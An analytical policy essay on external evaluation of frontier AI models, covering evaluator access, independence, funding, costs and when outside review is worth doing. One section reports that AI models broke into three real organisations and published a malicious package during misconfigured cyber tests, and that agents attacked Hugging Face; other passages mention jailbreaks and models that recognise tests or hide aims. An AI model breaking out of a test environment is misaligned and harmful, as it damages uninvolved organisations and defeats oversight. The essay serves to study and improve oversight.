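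The developer's staff would also have to build the interfaces and supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak for AL3, since a company's willingness to grant shallow access doesn't show that it would find deep access worthwhile.

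Remote interfaces seem to be the best way to give evaluators deeper access for most tests. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends commands that fine-tune the model or return selected activations. The developer can log every command and set the evaluator's account to expire. The interface's responses can still leak information, so the developer may want to limit the number of requests.

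Secure rooms are better suited to documents, training data and other material that an evaluator needs to read but not keep. The usual precautions include screening visitors, escorting them and banning wireless connections on outside devices. Secure rooms are inconvenient for experiments that run for days, though an evaluator could start them there and return for the results.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer, could let an evaluator analyse a model without letting her or a thief copy it, and could keep her test questions secret from the developer. The technology isn't ready for routine use on very large models. According to Charnock and colleagues, it still needs to handle large computations more efficiently, and current systems require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

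A fourth option is for the developer's staff to run the tests on the evaluator's behalf. She would send them code or training examples, and they would send back the scores. This exposes very little, but she has to trust them to use the right version of the model and report everything. She could partly check this by including questions she has already put to the model herself. The arrangement could work well for a fixed procedure, such as training on one example and repeating a test, but it would work poorly for investigating hidden aims, where each question depends on the previous answer.

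### Which questions justify which access

An evaluator checking whether the public is protected needs the finished product and versions with individual safeguards switched off, but has little use for activations. Some inside information can save time in the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and known weaknesses, to help them find new ones.

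Fine-tuning access is justified when the question is how dangerous a model could be, particularly if the developer claims that the model lacks an ability or has unlearned it. Evidence from Che and colleagues and from AISI's game supports this, and evaluators can fine-tune a model through a remote interface without the developer releasing the weights. The case is especially strong for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because attackers will be able to fine-tune it and the weights will not stay secret.

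Evaluators looking for hidden aims should start with visible reasoning and good sampling controls, which need few resources and have worked better so far. Access to activations is worth adding if a model seems to recognise its tests, or if a developer's safety case depends on the model's good behaviour in them. The evaluator would need experience with the tools and enough time to check them on known cases. AISI's blue team ran short of time after 240 person-hours on five fairly small models, so four working days of white-box access to a frontier model would probably achieve very little.

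Evaluators can answer some questions without access to the model's internals. To find out why a behaviour arose, they need the training data and the records of the training run. To find out whether a company follows its own rules, they need access to its documents and staff, which an embedded evaluator would have.

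## Independence, payment and cost

An external evaluator can read a developer's documents and question its staff only for as long as the developer allows it. The developer usually chooses its evaluators and decides what they may see, and sometimes it also pays them. When all of these conditions apply, the evaluator is independent only in having a different employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

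### Admission, money and the right to publish

Refusing the developer's money does not make an evaluator fully independent. Britain's AISI, which the government funds, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

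*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, classes AISI as a second party, alongside OpenAI's own network of red-teamers. That seems too harsh, since AISI chooses its methods and published unfavourable results about GPT-6 Astra. The label makes more sense if a second party is any evaluator who needs an invitation, unlike a journalist who finds a flaw in a released product.

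The right to publish matters at least as much as payment. In October 2026 Anthropic began sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

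UA.News places SecureBio in the lowest tier. SecureBio's published principles say that developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, but this gives little protection if Anthropic can withhold the whole report.

A developer's right to veto a review can matter even when the developer does not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could veto or redact their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that were not vetoed, so they cannot tell from one unredacted review how often the threat of a veto makes evaluators more cautious.

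METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published the review together with a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which Anthropic redacted heavily. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones, and only METR has seen enough to judge.

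METR's record is some evidence against simple capture. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey that Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). That estimate was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for slower progress, although it may have pleased investors in the company's planned share sale. These findings are weaker evidence against subtler pressure, such as METR deciding not to pursue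 a question because it might lose its access.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, the main attempt to define independence for AI evaluators. SecureBio helped develop it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed too, so the evaluators largely wrote their own rules. SecureBio also describes how it applies each part of AEF-1.

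| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for versions with and without safeguards, and says in its report if the access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Accepts no funding that depends on results and no control by a developer; discloses its funding and other conflicts |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods, and controls the analysis and the writing |
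| Transparency | Lists the tests, tools, model versions and dates of access |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers identify confidential business information for removal, and says whether redactions affect the conclusions |

An evaluator can follow AEF-1 and still accept payment from a developer. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no payment for other assessments.

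SecureBio also protects its tests from the developer, which could train a model to answer the questions if it knew them. It holds back a private set of tasks that nobody else sees, does not share the solutions to its other private tasks, and reports only summary scores. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that protecting the evaluator's secrets gets too little attention, because most work on secure access protects the developer's instead.

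### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, the Forum published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluation organisations. They set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, does no other significant business with them, and never makes a payment depend on what they find.
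2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its employees.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company can redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a limited time.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and their funding would continue after such findings.
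5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including candid private conversations with staff.

The signatories do not object to payment as such. But a contract can follow the rule against tying payment to findings and still give the evaluator a reason to report favourably, because a company that dislikes one report need not commission another. The fourth condition addresses this and looks the hardest to meet. The complaint behind it is fairly old. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the main barriers for AI auditors.

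The fourth condition covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could learn much less even if they kept every right in the letter.

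### Bak-Coleman's objections

After the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman wrote about the Forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard leaves open several loopholes that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules close.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is employment. The question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS considers interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A former OpenAI employee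 also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but this does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor but does not bar the company's competitors from doing so. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could continue its work. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

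Two further objections are that evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that evaluators may be gentler because they hope for future access.

AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would probably read it to cover a recent job. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed them although the checklist question did not require it. A better defence of the standard is that a four-year ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who best understand these systems. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

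That defence is much stronger against a ban than against disclosure. The Forum should add recent jobs, consulting and job discussions to the checklist, which would take almost no effort. An evaluator who is negotiating for a job could also leave the assessment without much loss. The pressure to keep future access is harder to address, because disclosing it doesn't reduce it. A developer could reduce it by promising an evaluator access to its next several models, regardless of what the evaluator writes in the first report.

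### Accenture and METR

The two organisations that Anthropic has chosen for its embedded evaluations depend on it in very different ways.

Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by large companies. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict of interest in either company's press release. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. If the other business is significant, which seems likely, the arrangement fails the first condition of the open letter published the day Anthropic announced it. The arrangement may also conflict with Anthropic's own criteria, which, according to Punto Informatico, call for evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding.

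Accenture could lose the evaluation contract and damage its sales partnership with Anthropic if it wrote a harsh report. It is large enough to survive without Anthropic, whereas a small nonprofit that depends on one contract might not be. But Accenture's size gives the people who manage the partnership no reason to welcome bad news.

METR takes no fees and has disclosed its ties to AI companies in some detail. NPR quotes METR as saying that access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people on one project had close personal relationships with company staff. METR says it has since adopted a policy of weighing the skills it needs against possible bias.

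Some critics also raise concerns about METR's donors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the writer Kevin Bass's allegation that wealth from a stake in Anthropic helps to fund METR through the grantmakers Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the allegation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, put the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Forbes estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not go to his organisation.

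Moskovitz's reply does not fully answer the concern, because a foundation has more to give away when its shares rise. But the stake would bias METR only if METR expected its donations to depend on its findings about Anthropic, and a donor owning shares is weak evidence of that. METR's position still seems clearly better than Accenture's, since nobody at METR has to sell Anthropic's products. METR does depend on access, as does any evaluator that sees unreleased models.

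### An experiment with pollution auditors

Other industries have long had auditors who depend on the companies they audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. Under a similar rule, Accenture would have had to choose between its two roles.

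A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of how common the problem is than a single scandal can. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves.

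The researchers randomly assigned roughly half of 473 factories to new rules. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories under those rules then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

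The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the audit. It is weaker evidence about AI evaluators, who have reputations among other researchers to protect and often publish their methods. A second technician can also check whether a pollution reading is correct, while two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe. Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment does not show exactly how much each one contributed.

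### Pooled funds, fixed fees and assignment by lot

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between AI companies after a set period. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to the average audit fees of large American companies. The estimate assumes spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. At the same rate, a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

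A pooled fund would remove an evaluator's fear of losing one particular client. The companies would still share an interest in lenient evaluators, so the nonprofit's board would need members whom the companies did not choose. A company could also still give an unwelcome evaluator poor access.

If a regulator set the fees, a developer could not shop around for a cheap and superficial review. But the right fee would be hard to choose, because a short set of biology questions costs much less than weeks of work on long-running agents. If the fee were too low, evaluators would have to test less thoroughly. Regulators would also have little price data to guide them, because evaluators and developers rarely publish their prices.

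Assigning evaluators by lottery would take the choice away from the developer, which may be the most useful change. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, but the AI field has only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR, and many of them specialise. A single lottery could assign a biologist to examine a company's network security. The lottery would need a separate list for each subject, and some lists might have only two names. Everyone listed would also need security vetting in advance. Licensing could supply the lists. A draft US bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would have CAISI license private auditors.

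Governments can also pay evaluators directly. SecureBio has won contracts for biological evaluations from CAISI and, as part of a consortium, from the European Commission. This funding doesn't come from the developer, but the evaluator still needs the developer to give it access.

The repeat measurements would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a small sample of the first one's tests, which would need little time with the model and no new institution. This would catch false or careless results, but it would not show whether the first evaluator had tested for the right things.

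### What outside review costs, and who pays

Nobody seems to have published a full account of what one outside evaluation costs. The public figures cover only a few kinds of cost and mostly come from unusual cases.

| Cost | Public figures | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | At least $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years; no public price for an ordinary assessment | The developer, donors or taxpayers |
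| Bounties | $55,000 for Anthropic's public challenge; $171,800 for Gray Swan's | The sponsor, and testers who win nothing |
| Computing | About $400,000 of model use in six days during the Hugging Face investigation | Usually the developer |
| Expert time | About 22 hours of manual questioning in SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5; no public total for a whole assessment | The evaluator and its funders |
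| The developer's staff time | No public figure | The developer |
| Delayed release | No public figure | The developer and waiting customers |
| Leaks | No public figure | The developer, and the public if a leak helps an attacker |
| Distress to testers | No public figure | The testers |

Anthropic's commitment to Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, several times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask of a company. The commitment may cover more than evaluation, so it is a poor guide to the price of a single assessment.

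Bounties cost the sponsor little because most testers earn nothing. Anthropic's public challenge paid about $15 in prizes for each hour that participants spent on it, and four people received all the money. Those terms may be fair to people who enjoy the contest, but a developer could not expect a virologist to accept them.

Developers who give evaluators free computing spend less than its list price, because they already own or rent the machines. Evaluators might not be able to afford the same usage at full price. The free computing therefore contributes to safety testing, but it is also the kind of favour that METR warns about.

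### The shortage of experts

More funding does not quickly produce more evaluators. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The main drawback of putting six METR employees inside Anthropic is probably the loss of the work they would otherwise have done elsewhere.

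AI companies compete with outside evaluators for the same experts. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while entry-level research economists at Anthropic earn nearly three times as much. He adds that access to unreleased systems may tempt outside experts even more than the pay. Each expert who joins a developer strengthens its internal team and leaves fewer potential outside evaluators. Because of this shortage, strict rules about former employees can exclude evaluators who are hard to replace.

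External review also requires time from the developer's own specialists. For its November study, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, but neither organisation has said how many hours Anthropic's staff spent on the study.

### Delay, leaks and distress

For a large developer, delay could easily cost more than the rest of an external evaluation. Suppose a new model would add $5 million a day to a company's profit. Waiting an extra two weeks for an evaluator to finish would cost up to $70 million. The real loss may be much smaller, because many customers will buy two weeks later unless a competitor wins them first.

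An unfinished testing system can also delay a release. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the general public yet, and Altman hoped to do so a couple of weeks later. Hashim cites a report that the delay was partly meant to let the government finish its framework for testing models. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the delay cost.

There is no public estimate of how often outside evaluators cause leaks. The possible losses range from one embarrassing document to a stolen model, so an average loss would not be very informative.

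Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers may suffer psychologically from thinking like attackers and reading harmful material. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. The risk is probably greatest for people who test a model for abuse aimed at their own community, though they are often best able to recognise it. Developers could at least record how many testers withdraw or ask for help, which would show whether the support is adequate.

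### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Evaluations can also harm people who never agreed to take part. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, some of which it ran with the outside security firm Irregular. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and the incidents dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

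Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Misconfiguration and misaligned goals could both have contributed. A sealed network would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models were trying to do, but a model that respected limits might not have attacked a real organisation even when the network was left open.

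AISI has had similar incidents on its own systems, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so outside evaluation is not the underlying cause. Splitting the work between two organisations may still add a risk, since each can assume that the other has blocked internet access. Before a test, the developer and the evaluator should agree who will check the network, who will watch the agents, who can stop them and who will compensate any victim.

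No public total exists for what these incidents cost the affected organisations. An organisation that finds an intruder has to investigate and secure its systems even if nothing was taken, and it usually won't know at first that the intrusion was part of a test. Unless the developer or the evaluator pays, the victim covers these costs without benefiting from the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie argue for clear liability rules for AI companies on more general grounds. Such rules would also give developers and evaluators a reason to spend more on isolating dangerous tests, which is probably much cheaper than cleaning up after one that escapes.

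### Small developers and small evaluators

Many of these costs depend little on a developer's size. A test suite that uses $400,000 of computing is a minor expense for OpenAI but could consume much of a start-up's budget. A small developer may also have no spare engineer to build a special interface or answer an evaluator's questions. If every developer had to buy the same review, the largest companies would find it easiest to comply, and some small ones might stop building their own models.

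A contribution based on spending would help only if the large companies subsidised the small ones. At 0.05%, a developer that spent $20 million on AI would pay $10,000, which would cover little of a serious assessment. The fund could pay the rest for the few small developers whose models are unusually capable, and offer the others cheaper automated tests. That seems reasonable, because the danger depends more on what a model can do than on the size of its developer.

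Small evaluators have to keep specialists on the payroll between assessments, yet often get little notice of the next one. They also have to pay for lawyers to negotiate access and for secure equipment to handle dangerous results. METR has enough donations to refuse bad terms, but a group with only one client may have to let that client veto its report or else close. Stable funding would do more for such a group's independence than additional rules about conflicts of interest.

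## Choosing the points where outside review is worth its cost

Even a developer that can afford outside review at every stage has to choose which stages to have reviewed, because there are too few qualified evaluators to meet demand.

Outside review is most valuable when the decision is important and hard to reverse, the findings could change it, the developer's staff share a blind spot or stand to gain from a particular answer, and enough time remains to act on what the outsiders find. If one of these conditions is missing, even an excellent evaluator may add very little.

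### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the value of information (the expected gain from knowing a result before deciding) depends on these four conditions.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. Releasing the model brings a gain of 10 if it is sound and a loss of 200 if it is flawed. Holding it back is worth 0. The expected value of releasing it untested is

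0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 9.6 − 8 = 1.6

This is better than 0, so the developer would release the model. Now suppose the developer can first buy a test that catches 70% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. It then releases the model only if the test raises no alarm.

| Model | Test result | Probability | Decision | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No alarm | 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 | Release | +8.64 |
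| Sound | False alarm | 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096 | Hold back | 0 |
| Flawed | Alarm | 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028 | Hold back | 0 |
| Flawed | No alarm | 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 | Release | −2.40 |

The total is 6.24, so the test adds 4.64. It is worth buying if the fee, the delay and all other costs come to less than 4.64. A perfect test would add 8, the most any evaluator could contribute to this decision.

The test helps only because an alarm changes what the developer does. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw rises from 4% to about 23%, and releasing the model would have an expected value of about −37. If alarms were equally likely for sound and flawed models, the chance would stay at 4%, releasing would still be the developer's best choice, and the test would add nothing.

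A good test can also be useless if the developer is already so confident that no result should change its decision. With the same gains and losses, a developer that put the chance of a flaw below about 0.7% should release the model even after an alarm, because nearly all alarms would be false. One that put the chance above about 13% should hold the model back even after a clean result. The test is most useful when the decision is close, so disagreement among well-informed staff is a good reason to seek outside review.

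Test results are worth less when they arrive late. If the result arrives after half of the gain or loss has already occurred, the developer gets half the untested value (0.8) and half the tested value (3.12), for a total of 3.92. The gain from testing then falls from 4.64 to 2.32. It would fall further if most of the harm came early, for example because criminals copied published weights on the first day.

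An outside test that follows an internal one adds more if the outsiders don't share the staff's blind spots. Suppose the staff have run the test above and found nothing, which lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1.4%. Outsiders then run a second test, also with a 10% false alarm rate. If they catch 70% of the flaws the staff missed, their test adds about 0.9. If they have the same training and habits as the staff and catch only 20% of those flaws, it adds nothing, because the developer would do better to ignore their alarms. The second test is useful only if it catches more than about 36% of the flaws the staff missed.

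Finally, the developer may not bear the whole loss. Suppose the public would bear 180 of the 200 and the company only 20. After an alarm, the company could still expect to gain about 3.2 by releasing the model. The test would be worth 4.64 to the company and the public together but nothing to the company alone, so the company would have no financial reason to buy the test or act on its result. Liability or a public commitment made in advance can bring the company's interests closer to the public's.

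Nobody knows the true probabilities for a frontier model, so a precise answer from this kind of calculation would be misleading. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying reviews that cannot change the developer's decision. Before commissioning a review, the developer can ask its staff which result would make them decide differently. If the staff can't name one, the developer should redesign the review or spend the money elsewhere. The exception is a review that informs someone outside the company, as AISI's hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra did.

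### Setting thresholds and test plans

Outside review may be most useful for the effort it takes when a developer is writing its test plan, though developers rarely seek it then. The plan determines which risks anyone will look for and which results will count as bad. Staff who expect to launch a model in the autumn have an interest in a lenient threshold, and they are likely to overlook the same risks in the plan as in the model. A few experts can review a plan in a few days. They don't need access to the model, so they can't leak it, and their review need not delay the release.

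Some scientific journals do something similar with registered reports. They review the research question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agree in principle to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results*, a 2021 paper by Anne Scheel and colleagues, compared registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of the 71 registered reports.

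The comparison was observational, and researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis, so part of the gap probably comes from the questions they chose. But a 96% success rate is implausibly high for honest tests of uncertain ideas, and registered reports prevent researchers from reaching it by changing the analysis after seeing the data or leaving failures unpublished. An AI developer can do the same things by picking a threshold after seeing the scores or publishing only some of its outside reviews.

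In their policies, the companies promise little outside involvement at this stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 25% means that a framework partly addresses a criterion, with few details.

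| What the framework should promise | Scores |
|---|---|
| Outsiders vet the evaluation protocols or contribute to them | No company above 25% |
| The company seeks outside guidance on how much risk to accept | 0% for almost all; Google DeepMind 10% |
| Outsiders repeat the company's evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the rest lower |
| The company does not interfere with outside findings | 0% for all 12 |
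| The company has a clear protocol for go/no-go decisions | At least 50% for 10 of the 12 |

Most of the companies explain how they will decide whether to go ahead, but give outsiders hardly any say in the standards behind the decision. Those standards are often vague. Many thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", and no company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

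These scores measure what companies promise in their documents, and a company may consult outsiders without having promised to. Some of the documents are also out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring ended. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. They disclose this, and the other 11 companies show the same pattern.

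An outside reader of a test plan could start by asking which result would delay the release, who would make that decision, and what a competent attacker would try that the plan leaves out. Asking the first question would have revealed the missing threshold in Sequitur Research's test of GPT-6.2 Astra before the test began.

Models fail in ways that nobody predicted, and testers restricted to a fixed plan will miss those failures. The developer should leave part of the time for free exploration and allow changes to the plan, as long as it records each change and the reason for it.

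### Internal deployment, safeguards and release

The first internal deployment meets most of the four conditions. An agent with wide permissions can do permanent damage, and the developer can act quickly on a bad result. The people who built the monitoring are also poorly placed to imagine how it could fail, as outsiders showed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

But if a precaution gives up little of the gain, the developer should take it before testing. Suppose that, in the worked example, the developer could give agents narrow permissions that prevent the whole loss and keep nine-tenths of the gain. This would be worth 0.96 × 9 = 8.64, compared with 6.24 for testing the model and releasing it if there is no alarm. Even if the developer used narrow permissions after each alarm instead of holding the model back, testing would be worth only about 7.1. The developer should therefore start with narrow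 permissions and bring in outside reviewers before widening them. Real permissions will never prevent every loss, but the same reasoning applies whenever a restriction removes most of the danger while keeping most of the gain.

A better time to bring in outside attackers is when the developer is choosing safeguards. Filters and refusals are comparatively easy to change, so a bad result is likely to lead to a repair. Testers can also work on a prototype while the developer is still training the model, which leaves time for a search as long as Anthropic's first bounty. The developer should first measure what the model can do without safeguards, because hiring virologists to attack a biology filter is of little use if the model knows almost no virology.

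At release, the stakes are high but the other conditions are weaker, because the developer has a launch date and may have only days to respond. A large search for new problems will produce many findings that the developer is reluctant to act on. A narrower review is likely to be more useful. It would check whether the repairs worked, whether the final version behaves like the versions outsiders tested earlier, and whether it meets the thresholds in the plan. Such a review can still find a serious regression, as SecureBio's did.

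A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so the largest share of outside effort, including attempts to fine-tune away the safeguards, should come just before release.

### Major updates and incidents

Most updates are too small to justify a new review, and it is hard to identify the ones that do. Stelling and colleagues found several triggers in the frameworks. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised to repeat its evaluations at least every six months. Anthropic's framework specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power, and was the only one to get full marks for this. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

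None of these triggers would reliably catch a new tool, such as access to a user's email. A developer should therefore also call for a review when it gives a model new tools or permissions, or removes a safeguard. The evaluator can first repeat a small set of earlier tests and test further only if the results have changed.

The developer decides whether an update counts as major and has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. A simple remedy is to let an outside evaluator pick a few updates the developer classified as minor at random each year and test those too. This would cost little, and staff would know that any update might be checked.

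After an incident, another serious flaw may be so likely that the developer should pause regardless of what a new test finds, as in the example where the developer put the chance above 13%. Outside review then helps little in deciding whether to pause. It helps much more in deciding when to resume, because otherwise the staff who missed the problem would judge their own repair while worrying about lawsuits and their reputations.

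The questions METR and Redwood agreed to investigate about the attack on Hugging Face did not include what caused the behaviour or whether the fixes worked, the two that matter most for a restart. Because a wider scope is difficult to negotiate during a crisis, the developer could sign an agreement with an evaluator in advance, covering access, publication and the preservation of records.

An AI developer could also set a deadline for replying to an evaluator's recommendations. EU financial law, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets one for technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. A supplier has 60 days to tell its overseer that it intends to follow the recommendations or explain why not. If it doesn't reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer discloses this publicly. A developer could commit to the same terms without giving an evaluator any power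 to halt its work.

### Rules that fix the moment

A developer that chooses when to invite outside reviewers can pick a time when they are unlikely to cause trouble. Laws and standards can remove some of this freedom. The four examples below use different triggers for review.

| Rule | What starts a review | Must an outsider take part? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter | Trigger points set by the company, and the launch of a model on the EU market | Yes for the full assessment, with two exemptions; no for lighter tests | A voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act |
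| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar, once a year | Yes, to audit compliance | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | A schedule, or events such as a model update | Optional | A technical specification |
| EU financial rule on penetration tests | Every third test, if a firm uses its own testers | Yes; large banks may use only outsiders | In force, for financial firms only |

The EU code comes closest to a staged process. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, sets out two levels of assessment. A company that signs the code runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it may define by time, computing power, stage of development, or the model's tools and users. It must describe and justify these points in its safety framework. It also makes a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and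 again under certain later conditions.

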